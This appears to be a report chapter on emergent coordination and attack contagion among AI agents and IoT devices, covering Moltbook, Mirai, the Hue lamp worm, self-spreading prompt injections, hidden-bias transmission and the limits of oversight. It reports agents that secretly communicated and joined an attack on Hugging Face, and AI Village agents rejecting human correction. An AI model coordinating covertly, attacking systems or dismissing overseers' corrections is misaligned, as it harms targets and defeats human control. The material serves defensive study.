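*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes asking the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. They always answered one player. Against one player, it makes sense to stick with the first name that works. In a population, agents that did this rigidly would leave different pairs stuck on different names, so this strategy, which the models recommended, can't by itself explain how everyone came to agree. Agents following a memorised ending also wouldn't give up an established name when a few others kept using a different one.

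The reply is convincing about agreement across the population, but less so about the behaviour of individual agents, which could easily have learned from their training text to repeat what worked. The source of this habit matters less for oversight than the result, a convention that nobody chose. But the source does affect how far the finding extends, because agents in a situation unlike any published game may not settle on any convention.

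### Acting together or merely acting alike

Agreement alone is poor evidence of coordination. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the populations consistently settled on A. Nearly every agent preferred A before interacting with any other, so they would mostly have agreed without interacting at all.

Suppose two neighbouring houses each have an agent that charges a battery, and for a month both batteries always start charging in the same minute. Both agents may be waiting for the published electricity price to fall below ten cents, with no information about each other. Or one may be watching the price while the other starts whenever it detects the first battery's load on their shared cable, which would produce identical charging records.

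An experiment could show whether two agents charge their batteries at the same time because both follow the electricity price or because one follows the other. On a cheap night, the electricity supplier could send a false high price to the first agent only, so that its battery would stay idle. If the second battery charged anyway, its agent was following the price. If it stayed idle too, its agent was probably following the first. The supplier would have to repeat the test with the roles reversed, since either agent could be the follower.

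The remedy depends on how the behaviour arose, as it did with cascades and provider outages. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws the same distinction for bad behaviour. It can pass from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment can set it off in many agents at once.

Reading what the agents wrote can also help. *CollabSim* (2026) had groups of agents play an investment game and found that larger groups acted more alike. The logs showed that this came from distrust rather than cooperation. Each agent was putting its money into private investments because it expected the others to exploit it.

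### What the records of a wiki showed

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models began using a small German-language wiki as a message board. Over six weeks they posted about 18,000 times, mostly to help one another with timed research questions, while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages by hand. Investigators of such events usually have only a record of what happened, and they can easily test it badly.

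Murtuza examined whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would produce. The standard test shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times and counts how often the shuffled records look as coordinated as the real one. The first attempt found strong evidence of coordination, but it would have done so in any data, because the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, and no shuffle could exceed that total.

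After Murtuza corrected the mistake, the result reversed, and edits close together in time came from the *same* agent more often than chance would produce. Yet the agents were plainly communicating. By Murtuza's count, 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of those analysed, used the language of passing messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and the numbers of question rounds. An earlier search for everyday words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, before Murtuza sampled the edits to learn the agents' vocabulary.

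The timing test probably missed this because a note on a wiki works just as well if another agent reads it hours later. It is also hard to tell the agents apart. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, but Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the agents chose these names themselves. One agent using two names would look like two agents working together.

### A test based on information

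*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for coordination among agents that couldn't communicate. In the main experiments, ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Ten agents that always guess the same number as each other can't reliably make their guesses add up to a target, because their total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 304, they would alternate between 300 and 310 forever. They could reach 304 if, for example, four guessed 31 and six guessed 30, but nobody assigns those roles.

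Riedl's test measures how well an observer can predict what happens next from the agents' current guesses. For example, two agents might each guess high or low, with the next result depending only on whether their guesses differ. An observer who knows both guesses can predict the result exactly, but either guess alone is no help. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. If both agents follow the same signal, either guess is as informative as the pair, which is called redundancy.

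One version of the test gives a whole group a score:

score = (what the group's current error reveals about its next error) − (the sum of what each agent's guess reveals about it)

A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. If ten agents act identically, each guess provides as much information as the group's error does. If that amount is half a bit, the score is 0.5 − (10 × 0.5) = −4.5. Acting alike therefore lowers the score, and a positive score suggests that the agents complement one another. But the test can miss real coordination among agents that are also very similar.

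Riedl compared the scores with those from two kinds of shuffled record. One swaps the agents' identities, which removes any lasting roles. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own habits but breaks its alignment with the others. The time shift can't rule out a shared signal as the cause of that alignment. It would flag the two batteries as coordinated even if both were only following the price, because shifting one record by a few hours would destroy the match. Since every agent received the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, Riedl also removed the movements the whole group had in common.

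The main experiments used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups had plain instructions, a third also gave each agent an invented personality, and a third had personalities plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl found synergy in all three sets. The guesses of three agents taken together reliably helped predict the group's next error only in the set with the added instruction, where agents also settled into more distinct roles.

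*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes that instruction as moving groups from a chaotic state to a stable one. The stability had limited practical use, because the three sets of groups solved the puzzle about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better.

The test is also far from usable as a monitor. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual threshold for statistical significance on the group score, and about 5% would pass by chance alone. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups that played the same game. Someone monitoring one apartment building has a single group, no agreed target and tasks that change daily.

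### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had far more participants than any laboratory experiment. Its agents appeared to found a religion, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Many people took this as a sign that agents had begun to organise themselves.

Much of the coordination on Moltbook probably came from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw in the site also let people post directly as any agent. Even without that flaw, owners influence what their agents post, because they write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

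Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who tells it to post immediately will disrupt that pattern. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

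Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were influenced by people. Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including the religion and the private language. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, although Li couldn't classify the originators of two from the timing.

These percentages are rough. An agent whose owner schedules a script to post every four hours looks autonomous, and an agent that posts only when it finds something interesting looks human-steered. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which the agents had to log in again. But Li says in one place that the human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that the scheduled agents resumed before their owners came back.

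The clearest coordination on the site was almost certainly designed. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to one operator running scripts, but the comments varied in content, so there may have been several operators.

Researchers disagree about how much the agents influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with, and that no lasting leaders emerged. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. These findings are partly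 compatible, since an agent can learn a community's format without changing what it writes about, but they conflict on whether agents respond to feedback.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) adds that about 185,000 active agents produced many of the statistical patterns found in human communities, including in how activity is distributed and how discussions branch. This isn't strong evidence of coordination, because Moltbook copies Reddit's layout and its agents run on models trained on human writing, so similar patterns could appear even if the agents hardly affected one another. The agents had little back-and-forth conversation. When one commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks, according to Li.

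The AI Village, a smaller project, offers better evidence of mutual influence because observers can follow it closely. Its 27 agents, running on various models, share a group chat and work towards common goals for eight hours a day. Kozobarich observed in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that these agents treat agreement as evidence. In one case, they came to believe in a document that didn't exist and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it wasn't real, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them and pointed to the logs of their search. In another, they voted out an agent that had suffered a technical fault, and let the vote stand after an administrator explained what had happened. These are anecdotes, but they show that a group of agents can hold on to a shared belief even after the people in charge correct it.

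### Whether stronger models are the main danger

The most serious cases suggest that undesigned coordination is a problem of advanced models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents running on OpenAI's frontier models communicated with one another in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

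In some experiments, a group's performance depended on the model its agents ran on. In Riedl's guessing game, groups running on the small Llama 3.1 8B model mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, while several larger models did about as well as GPT-4.1. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all had favoured the wrong option and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on the other models.

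But capable agents don't reliably coordinate. When Anthropic had large groups of agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their work accepted. In Riedl's game, Qwen3 agents, which reason at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

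Training may matter as much as ability in how agents coordinate. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents readily follow one another partly because they were trained as subagents, which take tasks from another agent. If so, a less capable model with the same training might also be quick to follow its peers. Simon cautions that agents may independently discover the same channel because they share training or have similar instructions, rather than because they have a general tendency to organise.

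Some coordination needs very little ability. Q-learning programs kept prices high using a table of past results, and the theoretical version of the naming game reaches agreement with a few fixed rules. In both cases, there are few options, the same situation recurs many times, and each participant quickly sees the result of its choice. Agents that buy electricity or set delivery prices work under similar conditions. The frontier agents found a channel that nobody had given them and used it for tasks they had not practised together, which these simpler programs cannot do.

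Switching a small agent from a frontier model to a weaker one would make it less likely to find a new way to communicate, but would do little to stop two pricing agents from learning that cutting prices is unprofitable.

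## Attacks that spread through many small agents

An attacker can deliberately cause much of the trouble that small agents and devices cause by accident. The Netgear routers flooded a university with traffic because of a programming mistake, but home devices can also flood a service because somebody has taken them over. A group of compromised devices that one attacker controls is called a botnet, and the attacker chooses what to target and when.

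Botnets can work with weak devices. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic to one target until it can't serve anyone else. One home camera sending 2 megabits a second is no threat to a large website, but 300,000 of them send 600 gigabits a second. The target can't stop the attack by blocking one source. The cameras' owners seldom notice, because the cameras still work, and few people update or think about a device that is always on.

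### Mirai

The best-known device botnet, Mirai, appeared on 1 August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructed its history from the malware's code, victims' records and a network telescope, which records traffic sent to a block of unused internet addresses.

An infected device contacted internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, the attacker's servers installed the malware, and the newly infected device began searching too.

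Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute, 11,000 in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. The total then grew to between 200,000 and 300,000 and stayed there through September. In late November a new variant exploited a flaw in home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000 before falling to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

These were weak machines, most of which searched for new victims at under 250 bytes a second, about 6,000 times slower than Slammer, an earlier worm. That figure is an underestimate because the bots paused searching to guess passwords and carry out attacks. Even so, one attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs's website exceeded 600 gigabits a second, among the largest on record at the time. Others hit the French hosting company OVH, a Liberian telephone company, and Dyn, which directed visitors to many large websites. The November variant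 also caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks in about five months, many of them on little-known targets such as game servers.

A few companies' decisions largely determined which devices Mirai could infect. The researchers traced the passwords Mirai used to dozens of manufacturers, but a handful of large ones made most of the infected devices they could identify. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections, probably because vulnerable products sold well there.

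At the end of September 2016, somebody published Mirai's source code, and rival operators soon ran their own versions, which removed competing malware from the devices they infected. Researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, so shutting down one group would have left the others running.

### Device botnets in 2026

Device botnets have become much more powerful. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits a second, fifty times the size of the one on Krebs.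 An attack that large would require an average of about 10 megabits a second from each device, even if all three million took part. KimWolf and JackSkid also allegedly infected devices behind firewalls, which Mirai's random search couldn't normally reach.

Nobody knows exactly how large these botnets are. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that Aisuru had between one and four million devices. Tarre (2026), in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*, cites a figure of more than 500,000 from a report by the network operator Arelion. Counting is difficult because home devices often change their internet addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once.

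The effect of the March operation is also hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from such floods, blocked 935 attacks of more than one terabit a second in the first half of the year, 805 of them in the second quarter, after the operation. The count dropped to 251 in the third quarter, and a later report by Cloudflare (2026) links the drop to the arrests and seizures. But attacks of this size were six times as frequent in the second quarter as in the first, so the operation can't have had a simple, immediate effect. Part of the explanation may be that attackers were moving from botnet floods to reflection, in which they trick other people's servers into sending traffic to the victim.

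New botnets have appeared, and attackers can still exploit the old weaknesses. In August, Mirai-type traffic made up 46.5% of the attack data that Cloudflare blocked at the network level. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet that is still growing by guessing weak passwords and exploiting a router flaw from 2018. It is small, with about 2,000 active devices in mainland China in early September. Unlike Mirai, it stays on a device after a restart, and it lets its operators install other malicious software.

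A compromised AI agent in a household might not only send traffic and pictures, as a compromised camera can, but also read the family's calendar, spend money or open the front door. If the agent runs on a cheap board that calls a frontier model, a botnet of such agents would also let the attacker use that model at the owners' expense.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how an infection spreads by its reproduction number, R. For agents, R is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes before somebody cleans it. If the agent contacts c others in that time, and each contact has a probability p of infecting the other agent, then:

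R = c × p

If R is 4, one infection leads to four, then sixteen, and the tenth round alone adds more than a million. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1. A low p gives little protection if c is large enough. For example, a vulnerable device whose password was on Mirai's list had about a 16% chance (10 in 62) of being broken into on a single visit, but bots kept coming back.

Defenders can stop an outbreak without protecting every agent. If they protect a share v of the population at random, only 1 − v of an infected agent's contacts can catch the infection. The average number of new infections falls to R × (1 − v), which is below 1 when:

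v > 1 − 1/R

The share of agents to protect is 50% for R = 2, 75% for R = 4 and 90% for R = 10. Going slightly above the threshold makes a large difference. For R = 4, with 80% of agents protected, each infection causes 0.8 more on average, so an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five in total. With 70% protected, each infection causes 1.2 more, and the outbreak can keep growing until too few unprotected agents are left to infect.

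Cleaning devices faster also lowers R, since an agent that is infectious for half as long makes half as many contacts. But a cleaned device may still be vulnerable. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if its password had not been changed. In a simple model where every cleaned device becomes vulnerable again, new infections eventually balance cleanings, and the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R as well. With R at 4, three-quarters of the devices would be infected at any time, even with owners restarting them at the usual rate.

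The calculation assumes that agents mix at random and that the unprotected ones are scattered among the rest, which is often untrue. Suppose 750 of 1,000 agents are protected, but the other 250 are all copies of one heat pump agent that communicate mainly with one another. Each infected copy still communicates almost only with vulnerable agents, so R within that group stays close to 4. An operator who reported that 75% of all agents were protected would miss the outbreak.

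### Smart lamps and the importance of distance

Mirai could try any address on the internet, but some infections can spread only between nearby devices. Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, studied one such case in 2016, in Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate over a short-range radio system called ZigBee. They found a flaw that let them take control of lamps from a distance, and they recovered the secret key that lamps of the same type used to check software updates. With both, one infected lamp could send malicious software to every compatible lamp within range.

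The researchers took over lamps in real buildings from a passing car and from a drone that began its approach 350 metres away. They also installed software in which they had changed only the version name. They did not release a worm, so they could only calculate how one would spread through a city.

For that calculation they placed lamps at random on a flat, round city and assumed that an infection could cross any gap shorter than a distance D. With few lamps, it dies out in a small cluster. Once the number of lamps passes a threshold, a single connected group suddenly takes in most of the city. For a city of area A, the threshold is:

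N = 1.128 × A ÷ (π × (D/2)²)

Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. If the signal range D is 100 metres, the threshold N is about 15,000 lamps, and Ronen and colleagues thought Paris had almost certainly passed that number. But they also mention that Philips engineers thought the effective range in a dense city might be less than 30 metres. The threshold would be about 168,000 lamps at 30 metres, but only about 940 at 400 metres, the official outdoor range. Whether Paris was already vulnerable therefore depends mainly on how well the signal gets through walls.

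At the threshold, each lamp has about 4.5 others within reach on average, whatever the range. This is much higher than the one new infection per agent that R requires in a well-mixed population, because a lamp's neighbours are mostly one another's neighbours too, so many of an infected lamp's contacts are already infected. Counting contacts alone would therefore overstate the danger of an infection that spreads by proximity. Real lamps cluster in homes and offices rather than being scattered at random, and a gap such as a wide river could stop an infection that, according to the formula, could cross the city.

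Defenders can use the same threshold to work out how many devices to protect. If Paris had 60,000 lamps and the threshold was 15,000, protecting a random 45,000 (75%) would reduce the unprotected lamps to the critical density. *Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (2020) proves more generally that a critical density of protected devices exists for malware that spreads between neighbours.

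Dividing the home network into separate parts wouldn't stop this worm, because it would travel between lamps by radio without using the network. To limit a cascade, isolation has to cover every channel through which one device can reach another.

Ronen and colleagues report that Philips fixed the flaw that allowed remote takeovers and sent the lamps an update. An attacker who took over the lamps before the update could have disabled their update function, leaving owners no choice but to throw them away.

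### Instructions that spread between language models

Mirai and the lamp worm exploited flaws in ordinary software. Language-model agents have another weakness because they read instructions and information as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If the text also includes an instruction to pass it on, it could spread from agent to agent like a worm.

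Researchers have simulated attacks that spread between agents since at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied prompt injections that perpetuate themselves. Others showed that year how a malicious prompt could pass between people's email assistants. In some of the early simulations, agents shared a memory that stored incoming text word for word, so the surrounding software copied the malicious prompt and the attacker didn't have to get any agent to do it. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a team of agents running a chemical plant, with one agent controlled by an attacker. Malicious instructions spread through the team, and the defences that limited the spread tended to make the agents less willing to cooperate. The models in these simulations are now old, so the results are better evidence that attacks can spread this way than of how likely they are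 to do so today.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in two settings. One was a team of six agents working on a shared software project. They gave one agent a belief and the goal of spreading it, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its private notes ended up clearly advocating the belief. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a passion for whales, and others were harmful, such as the idea that AI systems should dominate people.

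The harmless beliefs spread more easily. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned their programming task to plan a project on translating whale sounds. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Seriously harmful actions were rare even among infected agents. When the first agent could contact only one other, the belief usually did not spread past the second.

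The other setting was a chain, which tested whether an instruction could survive many handovers. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. A newly infected agent then met a fresh one. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search to find messages that spread well, with requests that ranged from saving a small advertisement to deleting a user's files. These messages spread at a fairly constant rate from one handover to the next.

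An outbreak grows when R is above 1, which means that each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that it passes the instruction on in a meeting. p depended heavily on where an agent had saved the instruction. Agents that had saved it in the file describing their identity and goals, which they read whenever they woke, infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was only 17% for agents that had saved it in some other file, mostly because they didn't mention it. With four meetings per agent, R would be 2.2 in the first case and about 0.7 in the second.

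An obvious precaution is therefore to stop agents from rewriting the file that defines their goals. This probably wouldn't reduce p by quite as much as those figures suggest, because the agents chose where to save the instruction, and those that saved it elsewhere may already have been less persuaded by it.

Adding a short paragraph to an agent's instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas took fewer resources and worked even better, almost completely stopping transmission. Transmission stayed low even when the researchers searched for new messages that could get past the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the instruction. If every infected agent met four others and passed the instruction on half the time, R would be 2, and warning a random half of the population would bring it down to 1.

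A typical small agent's work also seems to protect it somewhat. Agents with tasks were less likely to spread the instruction than idle ones, mainly because they focused on their work and didn't mention it. Agents were also more suspicious when told the messages came from a social network. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the researchers' usual method produced no message that spread well. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading posts, but no sign that any had been very successful.

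Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. Attackers would often find it simpler to break into one machine that several agents share, or to flood a website with posts. But they expect self-spreading instructions to become more useful to attackers as companies use more specialised agents, because the agent with the most valuable permissions may be reachable only through several others. If many agents are infected, operators may have to reset most of them at the same time, as ARPANET engineers had to do with every machine on their network.

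Resistance varied between models in ways that general ability didn't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every attempt, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect in the chain as the smaller Haiku 4.5. A household's safety could therefore depend on which model its cheapest agent uses. None of these models is among the latest, but owners of small devices may keep using old models for years.

An infection can also persist inside a single agent. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model tested could pass a harmful goal on to its own later sessions. If a saved note can revive the goal, restarting the agent may not remove the infection.

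The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that harmful behaviour can spread without an outside attacker, although how strongly it spread is uncertain. Some of the OpenAI agents cited their peers' attacks as a reason to continue, and they used methods that others had shared. However, Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may have attracted agents that were ready to misbehave more than it persuaded others to start. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

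### Influence that a filter can't see

A message may influence an agent even if it contains no suspicious instructions for a filter to find. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chains of six agents running on a small Qwen model. Language models can have hidden associations between unrelated things. For example, priming a model with a particular number can make it more likely to name lions as its favourite animal. The researchers instructed the first agent to favour such a number, let each agent talk to the next, and then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

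The preference passed down the chain even though no message in the analysed runs mentioned the animal. On average across ten numbers associated with lions, the last agent named lions about three times as often as an agent that had taken no part in a conversation. The rate was about twice that seen after conversations about random numbers, so part of the increase came simply from talking about numbers. The effect also weakened along the chain. Of the ten animals tested, the chosen numbers had a clear effect on the second agent for all ten, but on the sixth agent for only three.

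They also tested whether the method could make agents less truthful, using a chain of three agents. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the third agent scored 73.8% when the numbers were chosen to make the first agent less truthful, and 74.2% when they were chosen to make it more truthful. Having the conversation at all lowered accuracy more, since the same model scored 78.7% without one.

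An influence that fades at each step can't sustain an epidemic, whereas the instructions in the *Mind Viruses* chain kept spreading at much the same rate. The hidden associations also differ between models, so a number that affects one model may not affect another. A mixed population would probably be harder to influence this way, which is a better argument for using different models than the evidence on overload. The main worry is that the bias is hard to detect, because an operator reading the messages would see only a conversation about a number. A few test questions might reveal the bias, but only if the operator already suspected what it was.

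### One point of control for many agents

An attacker who compromises something that many agents share doesn't need the infection to spread from agent to agent, so protecting a 1 − 1/R share of agents doesn't keep the rest safe. If 75% of agents are protected, an attacker who can reach every agent directly still compromises the other 25%.

Shared credentials are one such point. In February 2026 The Verge reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a games controller had gained access to about 7,000 others, because DJI's servers accepted his vacuum's credentials as permission to reach other people's vacuums. The owners could not have prevented this, since the mistake was in a service that only DJI controlled. The Hue lamps had a similar weakness, because lamps of the same type shared the key that checked their updates. Once the researchers had extracted the key from one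 lamp, they could produce software that the others would accept as genuine.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a single theft, but the manufacturer then has to create, store and replace millions of keys, and the place where it stores them becomes a new target.

Update channels are a harder case because defenders need them. Philips could repair its lamps only because it could install new software on all of them, and an attacker who controlled that channel could have used it just as efficiently. Sending each update to a small group of devices first would give the manufacturer a chance to notice a malicious update, but would leave the rest exposed for longer when the update is an urgent repair.

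Agents add another shared point of attack, the model provider. If an attacker altered a model that many agents call, or the standing instructions that a manufacturer sends with every request, thousands of agents might change their behaviour at once. The devices themselves would not change, so someone inspecting a MimiClaw board would find its software intact. The board's limited tools would still restrict what the altered model could do.

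Unlike individual householders, a provider can employ security staff and repair a fault for every customer at once. Concentrating control therefore probably makes small attacks rarer and successful attacks much larger.

### Could compromised appliances black out a city?

Ronen and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a botnet of smart lamps could harm the power grid by switching all of a city's lamps on and off together. They did not simulate this, and the lamps use little power. An LED lamp uses about 10 watts, so a million use 10 megawatts. The European grid's reserve of 3 gigawatts is 300 times as much.

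Heaters and air conditioners pose a greater risk. At 2 kilowatts each, 1.5 million electric heaters would draw as much power as the whole reserve. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) argued in *BlackIoT* that an attacker might need far fewer. They simulated an attacker who already controlled many high-power appliances in the right area and could switch them all at once.

In one simulation, based on data from the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand caused a cascade of line failures that cut off 86% of the load. Such a rise would take an estimated 210,000 air conditioners. The extra demand was well within the grid's reserve, but it overloaded some power lines. When those lines disconnected, their current moved to others and overloaded them in turn. In another simulation, of a small model grid, it took a 30% rise in demand to make all the generators shut down.

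Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, and modelled in detail how its protective equipment, which can deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, would respond. They tried stronger attacks than the earlier study had. Some split the grid into separate parts or forced it to cut off customers, but it survived a wide variety of attacks without a general blackout.

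The reply is persuasive about the most extreme outcome, because real grids have such protections and a simulation that leaves them out will exaggerate the damage. But the attacks can still cause harm, since a family whose supply the grid operator cuts off to save the system is left without heating. The two studies also used different grids, so neither result is enough to predict how a third would behave. Both assumed that the attacker had already done the hardest part, which is gaining control of enough devices that use a lot of electricity. Most devices in the botnets of 2026 are cameras, recorders and routers, which use very little.

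Household agents could make it easier for an attacker to switch many appliances at once, since they already control heat pumps, car chargers and batteries. The attacker might not even have to take over the agents. If they all rely on the same electricity price, sending them a false price could have the same effect.

The defence also depends on protective equipment that responds well when many units act together. Germany's 50.2 hertz rule was a protective measure, but it became dangerous once it applied to enough solar panels.

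## Why checking each agent separately is not enough

A careful owner can guard against one agent being hijacked or malfunctioning by checking what it does and stopping harmful actions. With many agents, people soon run out of time to check them all, and even checking each one perfectly would miss some kinds of harm.

### How much people can read

If IDC's forecast for 2029 is right, the average agent will take about 217 actions a day, so the twelve in the rented house would take about 2,600. At ten seconds per action, one person would need more than seven hours a day to read them all. Checking all the world's agents this way would take about 75 million people working eight-hour days.

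People who approve many actions also stop reading them closely. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent for coding work. Partway through each session, one request included a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a language model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, even considering that the testers weren't working on their own projects, and so had less to lose than real users, and that Anthropic was making the case for its automated check.

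Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When a filter sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when checking them. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, though Anthropic's testers also got worse as requests accumulated.

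*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that a human can supervise only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". The rented house would exceed that limit. Davenport wants large swarms outlawed because nobody can keep track of everything they do.

People usually reply that supervisors can work from summaries and exceptions. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on field exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised a swarm this way. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play" for the whole group and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the swarm completed its missions.

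OpenAI supervises its internal coding agents by reviewing the sessions that a monitor flags. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or about seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code also seem to pay more attention to summaries than to single actions. They reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of its individual requests, although plans may need changing more often.

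These examples answer Davenport's limit of ten well, but in each one a single organisation controlled all the machines. Supervisors also have to trust whoever writes the summaries. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents to find the important parts. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators still thought they could not have done the work in the time available without these agents.

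A supervisor who waits for alerts will also get none if the monitor is off. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring for the evaluations that led to the attack.

### What an automated check costs

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model checked agents' actions as they worked. It detected 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Checking each run took about 47,800 tokens, spread over about eight checks of about 5,900 tokens each.

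CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* gives the October 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. If a check involves reading 5,700 tokens and writing 200, it costs:

(5,700 × $0.10 + 200 × $0.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00067

A dollar therefore buys about 1,500 checks. But checking an agent that takes 217 actions a day would cost about $53 a year, roughly ten times the price of the chip that runs MimiClaw. Checking 100 million actions would cost $67,000 a day. These figures assume Luna would do the job as well as the model in the study. OpenAI charges half as much for work that can wait, but a delayed check would come too late to stop an action.

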